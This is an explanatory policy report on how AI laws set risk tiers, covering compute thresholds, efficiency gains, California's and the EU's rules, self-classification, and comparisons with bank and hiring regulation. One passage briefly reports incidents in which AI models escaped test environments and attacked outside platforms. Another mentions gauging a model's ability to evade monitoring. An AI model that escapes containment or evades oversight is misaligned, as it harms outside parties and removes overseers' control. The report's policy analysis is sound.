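Their forecast starts with all the computing power used to train and run AI. Past data on training suggested that this total grows 6.3-fold a year, while a detailed analysis of chip supply and investment suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, for a combined estimate of about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years.

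The simulation divides this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90 per cent of training compute. Because the size of the largest run is uncertain, it varies in the simulation between 5 and 50 per cent of the year's training compute. The simulation then draws models of each size until it has used up the available compute.

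| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These counts are worldwide, and a given law could cover more or fewer models. Some developers will never offer their models in the EU, and the act's rules for general-purpose models may not apply to image and video generators. But a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, and the forecast leaves such companies out. The data also come from the research group Epoch AI's list of notable models, which omits many smaller ones.

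Epoch AI made similar projections and concluded that a regulator must either handle a large number of models or keep raising the compute threshold. An authority with just enough staff to examine 30 models would need several times as many people to examine 165.

Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. This keeps the workload steady, at a median of 14 to 16 models a year, though the plausible range is 6 to 35. But the threshold rises whether or not the models below it have become safe. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, a new model trained with as much compute as today's largest would fall below the threshold in about 18 months. That new model would probably be much more capable than today's largest, because its developer would have better methods.

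### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

As methods improve, a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability, so a model as dangerous as those lawmakers had in mind can stay below the compute threshold they set.

Measuring this takes some care, because most tests become too easy within a few years or even months, and old and new models rarely share a useful one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale. They relate a model's score on a test to the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

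score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Models with no tests in common can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. With every model on one scale, Ho and colleagues compared how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same capability. They estimated that compute efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

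At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when a law sets its compute threshold would take 10^26/6^t operations t years later. An earlier study Ho co-wrote, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found slower gains, close to threefold a year.

| Years after the law sets the line | Operations needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Operations needed if it grows threefold a year |
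|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The compute requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. Tenfold is also the gap between California's threshold and the EU's. With inflation at 3 per cent, bank thresholds lose only about 3 per cent of their real value a year.

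The calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at a constant rate, that small training runs benefit as much as large ones, and that every developer has the new methods, though the best methods may stay secret for a while. It also concerns general capability, averaged over many tests. The compute needed for a specific ability, such as finding software flaws, could fall faster or more slowly than that average.

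Training runs are growing, so a legislature that wants to cover a steady number of leading developers should raise its compute threshold every year. But training is also becoming more efficient, so to cover every model above a given level of danger, it should lower the threshold and accept that the number of covered models will grow very quickly. A legislature with both goals can't rely on a single compute threshold for long, because one goal requires raising it and the other requires lowering it.

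### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 operations

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the clearest evidence so far that this drift has reached the laws in force. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

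California's legislature meant its training-compute threshold to identify frontier models. A leading model can now be trained with less compute than that, so the threshold misses some of the models it was meant to cover. The EU's threshold is lower, so it is less likely to miss them.

Kaplan's disclosure still does not settle which Claude releases California's law covers, because "most" allows for exceptions, and those may be the most powerful models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, forum user backslashN (2026) took the news as very bad for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

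The method of counting could also change the answer. The California Department of Technology notes that the state's count includes later reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, then releases an update after another 2 × 10^25. The first release totals 9 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 line, but the update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it.

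Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that Kaplan's figure includes the training after the original run, according to backslashN. That removes one possible discrepancy, but the statutory definition doesn't mention compute that went into a different model, such as a large "teacher" whose outputs trained a smaller one. A developer that uses distillation heavily could reach very different totals depending on how it counts that compute.

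A developer can also be in the tier while some of its models are not. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so a single training run above 10^26 operations would make it a large frontier developer. But its risk framework would have to cover only its frontier models, and it would have to issue a transparency report only when it released one. A company subject to California's strictest duties could therefore release a leading model trained below the compute threshold without having to report on it to the state.

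### How soon other developers catch up

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The time these models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how soon a capability spreads from a few large developers to the middle tier and beyond.

This lag matters more when efficiency is improving quickly. Suppose a closed model reaches some dangerous capability with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer whose methods have kept pace can match it six months later with only about 8 × 10^25. The second model is below the threshold and so outside the tier, though it can do the same things as the first. If its developer publishes the weights, users can also remove the safeguards.

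The lag is hard to measure exactly. Leading companies may hold back their strongest models, which makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, and benchmarks may overstate the ability of models trained with those tests in mind. But even a one-year lag would be no longer than the interval between California's reviews of its definitions, and the legislature would then need more time to change them. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervisory tier, whereas AI developers stay in lower tiers while their models reach capabilities once found only in higher ones.

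### California's review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. The law requires it to consider whether a developer can know before training or deployment that a definition will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether someone other than the developer can verify it. The department must also consider public comments and comparable thresholds elsewhere, and follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

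Compute used to do well on all of these tests but now does less well. A developer that keeps adding reinforcement learning to a finished model may cross the compute threshold long after it planned the original run. Compute is also harder to count, because the formula 6·N·D doesn't cover the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Outsiders have trouble verifying the figure, and for much of 2026 they overestimated the compute of some of the world's most closely watched models. An auditor with access to the developer's hardware records could do better, but the public can't check the figure.

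The statute also says the review should make the definition of a frontier model apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, interprets the review as a way to stop the law from covering more and more developers as training runs grow. That interpretation would favor a higher compute threshold, but Kaplan's figures suggest that the threshold would need to be lower to match the frontier. Neither change would help with a model that is no longer at the frontier but is still dangerous.

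A separate set of recommendations came out first, on 18 November 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom announced the results of a study by the state's Government Operations Agency, written with advice from four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The main proposals do not include a new compute threshold, but standards that apply to every developer would make the threshold less important, much like the leverage floor for banks.

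The governor justified the proposals partly by dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's law did not cover an early incident of this kind, which involved an OpenAI model. The governor did not blame the compute line for that gap in the announcement. The law could also miss such incidents because it requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that hurt nobody could fall outside that duty however much compute the model had used, so lowering the line would not change this.

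### Measuring capability directly

If compute is only a stand-in for capability, a law could measure capability itself. The EU's act already does so in principle, with its test of "high-impact capabilities". But a model has no single capability score that everybody would agree on.

A model's test results depend on how much computing the tester lets it use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied this limit for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a higher limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve and even the apparent speed of progress. AISI had already found in March 2026 that modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity. A developer that wants a lower tier therefore has a reason to test with a low limit, and it could do so without reporting any false scores.

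A law could deal with this by fixing the tests and the budget, or by having a public body run them. But the scores would still come late, because a developer learns a model's score only after training much or all of it, when the weights already exist and someone could steal them. The tests also need constant replacement as models outgrow them. So capability scores work better for confirming or correcting a model's tier than for giving its developer early notice of it.

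### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pretraining is the original run, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its remaining error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight on average, its "perplexity" is 8 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

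Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a loss threshold avoids the drift that weakens a compute threshold. Loss can also show changes that compute alone might not. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and at a rate of about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A loss threshold set one year ahead at the old pace would have been reached in less than two months at the new one.

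Kaplan's main objection, in an article replying to Pachocki, is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a later model, o3, scored 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

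These comparisons also cast doubt on compute as a guide to risk, because OpenAI described GPT-4.5 at its release as its largest model. California's count of training compute includes reinforcement learning, but a given number of operations may not add the same capability there as in pretraining.

凤凰网 also reports Kaplan's argument that developers could easily game a loss limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. A limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

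Loss is also hard to use as a legal threshold because the figure depends on the text a developer tests on and on how its software splits that text into tokens. A loss of 2.1 at one company is therefore not equivalent to 2.1 at another. A regulator would need its own secret sample of text and a common unit, such as error per character. That is feasible, but no public body has such a test in place.

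### Revenue, research spending and users

The remaining candidates describe the company or its market. They are easier to audit than anything inside a model, and algorithmic progress doesn't make them less useful.

California uses revenue to choose among frontier developers because it shows who can afford to comply, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024 to build very powerful AI, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request, was sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a developer, such as its size. LawAI, a legal research institute, agreed in its comments that compute, together with other measures, was preferable for the time being. Both judgements came before Kaplan's disclosure.

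A threshold based on research spending would have covered that startup. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead of the model, with spending on AI research as one possible trigger. This spending includes the experiments and reinforcement learning that developers use to find better algorithms, so it rises with progress that a training-compute threshold misses. But accountants have some freedom in what they count as research, and a company that copies published methods can build a capable model while spending little on research.

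The number of users measures how many people and companies a flaw in one model could reach at once, which scoring each firm separately does not capture. The EU's act uses this as a secondary measure. When the Commission considers designating a model, it presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. But users can be counted only after release, so the measure misses models that developers use only internally. Nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run on their own machines.

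| Measure | When the developer knows it | How an outsider could check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly before training | Hardware records | Efficient models, distillation, extra computing after release |
| Capability tests | After much of the training | Repeat the tests | Results vary with the tester's effort and budget |
| Pretraining loss | During training | Run the model on a secret text sample | Gains from reinforcement learning |
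| Revenue | After the year ends | Audited accounts | Well-funded developers with few sales |
| Research spending | From its budget | Accounts, with some judgement | Cheap copies of others' methods |
| Number of users | After release | Sales and account records | Internal use and downloaded copies |

A law that combines measures must also specify how they combine. Suppose 100 models are dangerous enough to belong in the top tier, a compute line catches 80 of them and a revenue line 70, and the two miss models independently. Requiring a model to be above both lines would catch 56 of the dangerous models, while requiring it to be above at least one would catch 94 but also cover more harmless models. California requires both for its strictest duties. The EU's act is more like a law that requires only one, because the Commission can designate models.

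## What happens when organisations classify their own AI systems

Under the EU's AI Act, the tier of most systems depends on the use their provider intends, not on compute or revenue, so providers largely classify their own systems. New York City's law on hiring software, Canada's rules for federal departments and AI developers' safety frameworks also let organisations do this. The EU's high-risk duties have not started yet, so most of the evidence on how organisations classify their own systems comes from elsewhere.

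### Four exemptions from the high-risk tier

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) traces the act's categories to an abstract risk assessment, in which lawmakers judged whole kinds of use in advance. A system may be much less risky than others with the same use, so Article 6(3) lets its provider exempt it if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that would and would not qualify for the exemption.

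| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as useful or less useful |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Assessing the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions |
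| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in an individual case |

To be exempt, a system has to meet only one of the conditions, and the provider doesn't have to show separately that it is safe. The Commission accepts that some risks may remain, but it wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, and a system that materially influences a decision should not be exempt. Promising human review of the output doesn't exempt a system either, since the act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

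A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, however small its task, because profiling rules out all four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting which of them will do a job well is.

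These guidelines are not final. The act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission now plans to adopt them by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act.

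The exemptions apply only to the uses in Annex III. For AI inside products such as medical devices or toys, the main question is often whether the system is a "safety component". The law that amended the act in July 2026 gives providers more say over this. According to its preamble, a system has a safety function if its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Performance optimisation alone doesn't count. The Commission's draft guidelines, written before that law, are stricter. Paul Weiss, a US law firm, reads them as covering any component whose failure would endanger people, even if the provider calls it a "performance optimiser". The Commission will have to reconcile the two approaches in its final guidelines.

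### A recruitment tool on both sides of the line

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, extracts each applicant's education and work history, and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications, so the software is high-risk unless an exemption applies. In its draft, the European Commission exempts an almost identical example as a narrow procedural task, but mistakenly cites the provision on preparatory tasks.

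The company then adds a score showing how well each applicant fits the job. This makes the software high-risk, even if recruiters read every CV and often ignore the score, because the score only has to influence the decision appreciably. The software also now evaluates personal aspects of the applicants, which is profiling, so no exemption is available.

A search function is harder to classify. In another of the Commission's examples, a recruitment agency's tool searches social media, job boards and the agency's own CV database for people who meet criteria such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. The Commission considers this tool high-risk. Yet a recruiter who searches the exempt database for applicants with five years of experience also gets something very like a shortlist. The two cases might be distinguished by whether the recruiter or the software does the choosing, but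 software that lists the closest matches first does some of the choosing too. A provider could honestly classify such a product either way, and classifying it as not high-risk is much cheaper.

The company can't avoid the high-risk classification by selling the CV reader and the scoring function as separate modules. If they work together to influence hiring decisions, the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system, and it applies the same reasoning to AI agents that pass work to one another. Terms of service that forbid customers to rank applicants would not help if the company's advertisements showed recruiters ranking them.

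The Commission also applies this test to general-purpose products. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot's intended purpose includes those uses. A customer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants changes its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to classify it correctly.

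### Registration and fines

A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system. The European Commission expects the provider to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the use is on the list, which condition applies, and why the system doesn't involve profiling. No official approves this document in advance. The provider keeps it in case a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act, asks for it.

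The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, but the EU's data protection authorities objected and lawmakers kept a simplified version, as Paul Weiss reports. The database will give authorities a list of claims to check and let customers see, before they buy a system, whether its provider has claimed an exemption.

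However, registration covers only exempt systems whose use is on the list. The Commission treats software that schedules job interviews as a listed use with an exemption, so its provider must register it. Software that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements is outside the listed use, so its provider does not have to register it. A provider that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to argue that its product's use is not on the list. An authority looking only at the database would not find that product.

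If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, it can order corrections and impose a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million, while one with a turnover of €5 million could pay only €150,000. Under the audit condition, the expected fine must at least equal what the company saves by misclassifying. If the high-risk rules would cost the small company €100,000, the authority must therefore catch at least two out of three false claims, even if it always imposes the maximum fine.

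Authorities may find it hard to prove that a provider meant to avoid the rules when the Commission's own examples are so similar. The cost of complying with the high-risk tier is also uncertain, because many of the technical standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, mentions only one finished standard, on quality management. Providers may disagree about a borderline product partly because they expect different costs.

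### How consistently people classify AI systems

Some wrong classifications will be honest mistakes. For *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner studied 78 employees of a global company with over 100,000 staff who used a web tool based on the final text of the act. The employees answered questions about a system, including whether it was a listed use, met an exemption or involved profiling, and the tool then assigned a tier. Two legal experts had checked the questions.

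Eleven of the employees each classified a real AI project from their own work, such as software for contracts or for heating and ventilation, while researchers watched. The researchers then wrote statements based on what they had noticed and asked the participants whether they agreed. The other 67 worked alone while the tool recorded how long they spent on each question and which explanations they opened.

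Employees had trouble with the legal definitions and with working out what the act covers, but clear explanations and examples helped significantly. The first 11 participants had different projects, so their answers can't show how often two people would put the same system in the same tier. The other 67 responded to internal announcements, so they may have been more interested in the act than their colleagues were. Classifying a system for a research project brings no savings, and a product manager facing a deadline might resolve the same doubts differently.

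Software could make classifications more consistent. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a language model that could look up material on the act as it sorted invented scenarios into four risk levels. On high-risk scenarios, the model scored about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But each scenario clearly stated the system's intended use. In practice the provider writes that statement, and if it is inaccurate, a program could apply the rules perfectly and still misclassify the system.

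Even specialists can find many systems hard to classify. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under drafts of the act. It found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40 per cent. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, whereas the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent. The unclear share is probably smaller now, because the final text added the four exemptions and the draft guidelines settle many individual cases. The sample was also not random, so its percentages don't describe the whole market.

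### New York City's hiring law

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the group it selects most often, the first group's impact ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 0.8 is a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, but the city sets no minimum.

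The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally important factors is not covered. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh a score, and an employer that decides it is not covered doesn't have to tell anyone.

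In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The shortage of published audits may not be a sign of mass evasion. Some employers may use no such tool, and others may use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. The students may also have missed documents that were hard to find. If 5 per cent of the 391 employers used a covered tool, about 20 had to publish an audit and nearly all of them did, but if 40 per cent used one, nearly nine in ten of those employers broke the law. Wright and co-authors call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

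Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or their makers may have corrected them before the audit. But an employer with a bad result could also stop using the tool, or change how much weight it gives the score and conclude that the law no longer applies. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to tools without published audits.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 suggests that employers had little to fear from enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law mainly by responding to complaints, and it received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. Applicants also have little chance to complain about a tool they were never told about, so an employer that ignores both the audit and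 notice requirements is less likely to attract a complaint than one that ignores only the audit requirement.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also could not always tell how an employer used its software, so these are not proven violations. But such a large difference suggests that the department was not looking hard enough.

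The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use can count as a separate violation. With so few complaints and such limited checks, employers had little financial reason to decide that a borderline tool was covered. The EU's fines are far larger, and its database will record at least some of the kinds of decisions that go unreported in New York.

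### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government gives its departments less freedom over the criteria. Since 2020, departments that want to automate all or part of an administrative decision about a person or company have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire on topics such as the people affected, the data, the role of the software and how easily someone could reverse a bad decision. Each answer is worth points, and the percentage of the maximum score determines the impact level.

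| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias. If the answers earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the department deducts 15 per cent from its impact score. A system that scores 55 per cent drops to about 47 per cent and moves from level III to level II. A system at 45 per cent drops to about 38 per cent but stays at level II, so the deduction matters most to departments whose scores are just above a threshold.

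The level affects how the department may use the system. Software may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a human must make it at levels III and IV. Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees government spending and administration.

Departments must publish their results, and most of the published assessments are at level I or II. Departments may be understating the risks of their own projects. Alternatively, governments may mostly automate routine work, and officials may drop or redesign the riskiest projects before completing an assessment. Both explanations fit the published distribution. To help distinguish between them, an outside assessor could answer the same questions about a sample of systems, particularly those that scored just below 50 per cent, and compare the results.

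The immigration department's software for sorting visitor visa applications shows how design can affect the level. The department rated it level II. The software can find that a routine application meets the eligibility requirements, but only an officer can refuse one. This safeguard reduces the system's impact, but the software also influences which applications get a closer look, so it affects applicants beyond the decisions it makes itself.

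Departments had also published only a few dozen assessments when the government released a register of more than 400 federal AI systems in November 2025. Many of those systems do work, such as translation or research, that doesn't require an assessment. But the register gives outsiders a list of systems to ask about, including those without a published assessment. New York has no comparable list of hiring tools.

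### Banks and insurers

Banks have long sorted their own statistical models by importance, including models that decide who gets a loan. The US Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised their advice on this in April 2026. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, bases a model's "materiality" on its purpose and on how much business depends on it.

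If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it needs only to keep track of the model and watch for changes that could make it material. For more material models, the guidance recommends closer testing and "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. It also advises banks to consider their models together, because several may depend on the same data or assumptions. That could catch models that each look immaterial but would all fail at once.

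Banks don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies write that failing to do so "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. An examiner who thinks a bank has underrated a model's risk must therefore show that this has led, or could lead, to one of those outcomes. Banks gain less from underrating a model's risk than German banks did from underrating their borrowers' risk, because a lower model rating saves testing costs but doesn't directly reduce required capital. But the agencies have also given examiners less power to correct the rating.

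The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that replaces a credit-scoring formula with an AI agent would move from a system the guidance covers to one it doesn't. The agencies expect the bank's general risk controls to cover such systems for now. They plan to ask for information about them, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*.

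On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a broader proposal with 12 draft "sound practices" for the use of AI in finance (FSB, 2026). They cover firm-wide governance and each stage of developing and using AI. Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, chairs the committee responsible, so some American commentators treat the proposal as a sign of Fed policy. The FSB plans to publish the final report later in 2026 (Scottish Financial News, *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI*).

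In *The Fed Just Told You the Price of the Light Touch*, Meghji expects banks to get lighter supervision for low-risk uses of AI only if they can show which uses are low-risk. Meghji, a former FDIC official who now runs an AI company, advises banks to write down their criteria before they classify anything, so that they can defend the result to an examiner. Meghji says most banks think they have about five AI systems but usually have about 50, many of them inside products they bought from others. These figures are an impression rather than survey results, and Meghji has services to sell. But a bank can easily overlook AI that a supplier added in an update, and so fail to classify it.

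Insurers in the EU use some AI systems whose risk tier is set by law and others that they classify themselves. The AI Act lists the use of AI to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance as high-risk. Most other uses, such as pricing car insurance or handling claims, are covered by an opinion that the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority issued in August 2025. The authority expects insurers to assess each system by factors such as the sensitivity of the data, the number of customers affected and how independently the system acts, and then to match their record-keeping, human oversight and other controls to the result.

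The opinion interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties. It addresses the national supervisors that already examine insurers, so a supervisor with access to an insurer's records can ask why the insurer put a claims system in a low tier. No supervisor routinely asks New York employers such questions about their hiring software.

### AI developers' capability levels

Several developers of the most capable AI models have also created their own tiers. They have published frameworks that define levels of dangerous capability, and they promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. In 2025, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had reached a level. At OpenAI, an internal safety group made recommendations and the company's leadership decided, with oversight from a committee of the board.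 Outside testers could contribute evidence but had no vote in either company's decisions.

Developers do sometimes choose the higher tier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its Level 3 safeguards as a precaution. The company had set that level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological or similar weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this but, unlike with earlier models, could not clearly rule it out. The safeguards included filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

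Anthropic's upgrade is a counterexample to the idea that firms always understate their risk. An authority that used the same rule, putting a model in the higher tier unless the developer could show that it belonged in the lower one, would depend less on conclusive test results. But Anthropic chose the tests and decided what counted as ruling out the danger, and other companies with the same doubt could choose the lower tier. One voluntary upgrade also can't show how a developer would act if the higher tier delayed a major product by a year.

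The same release also shows a weakness in tiers that a developer defines for itself. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had amended its policy so that the Level 3 security standard no longer required protecting model weights against employees with access to the systems that process them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had reduced the higher tier's requirements just before placing the model in it.

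There is an innocent explanation for this too. Theft by trusted employees is among the hardest kinds to prevent, and Anthropic may have concluded that the original wording committed it to more protection than the level was meant to provide. It published the amendment, but an outsider who saw only that the model had reached Level 3 would not have known that the standard had changed. Relaxing a tier's requirements can save a developer the same work as understating a model's capability, without requiring a false statement.

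California's SB 53 now gives these private tiers some legal force. Large frontier developers must explain in their published frameworks how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and judge whether a model has reached them. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about following it. A developer may still relax a level shortly before one of its models reaches it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within the 30 days.

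## How companies influence where the lines are drawn

Companies can also try to change the tiers by testifying, writing to legislators, suing regulators and drafting bills. Much of this activity leaves a public record. Banks and insurers have been doing it for longer than AI developers, and the consequences of some of their efforts are already known.

### Silicon Valley Bank asks for a higher threshold

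In a written statement for a March 2015 Senate Banking Committee hearing on the rules for regional banks, Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the $50 billion asset threshold for the Federal Reserve's enhanced standards. The bank had about $40 billion in assets and expected to cross the threshold. Becker argued that the bank, like other mid-sized banks, posed no systemic risk, and that complying with the standards would divert significant resources from financing young technology companies without making the bank much safer.

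Three years later Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 31, with more than a dozen Democrats in favour. Becker's statement was about a $40 billion bank. Even if he was right about that bank, he gave no reason to treat one five times as large the same way, and SVB had about $212 billion in assets when it failed.

In March 2018, the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's own budget analysts, estimated that the bill would slightly increase the chance that a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets would fail.

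Some people with no stake in SVB also thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor in charge of supervision, suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be better. Barney Frank, co-author of the Dodd-Frank Act, also supported an increase, and says he did so before he joined Signature Bank's board in 2015. Congress might well have raised the threshold to $100 billion even if no bank had asked. The further increase to $250 billion is harder to explain without the regional banks' lobbying. SVB, Signature and First Republic all had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets when they failed.

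### MetLife goes to court

Regulators selected US insurers for federal supervision individually instead of using a size threshold. Dodd-Frank created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council could designate a non-bank company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten US financial stability. It designated AIG and Prudential Financial in 2013 and MetLife, the largest US life insurer, in December 2014.

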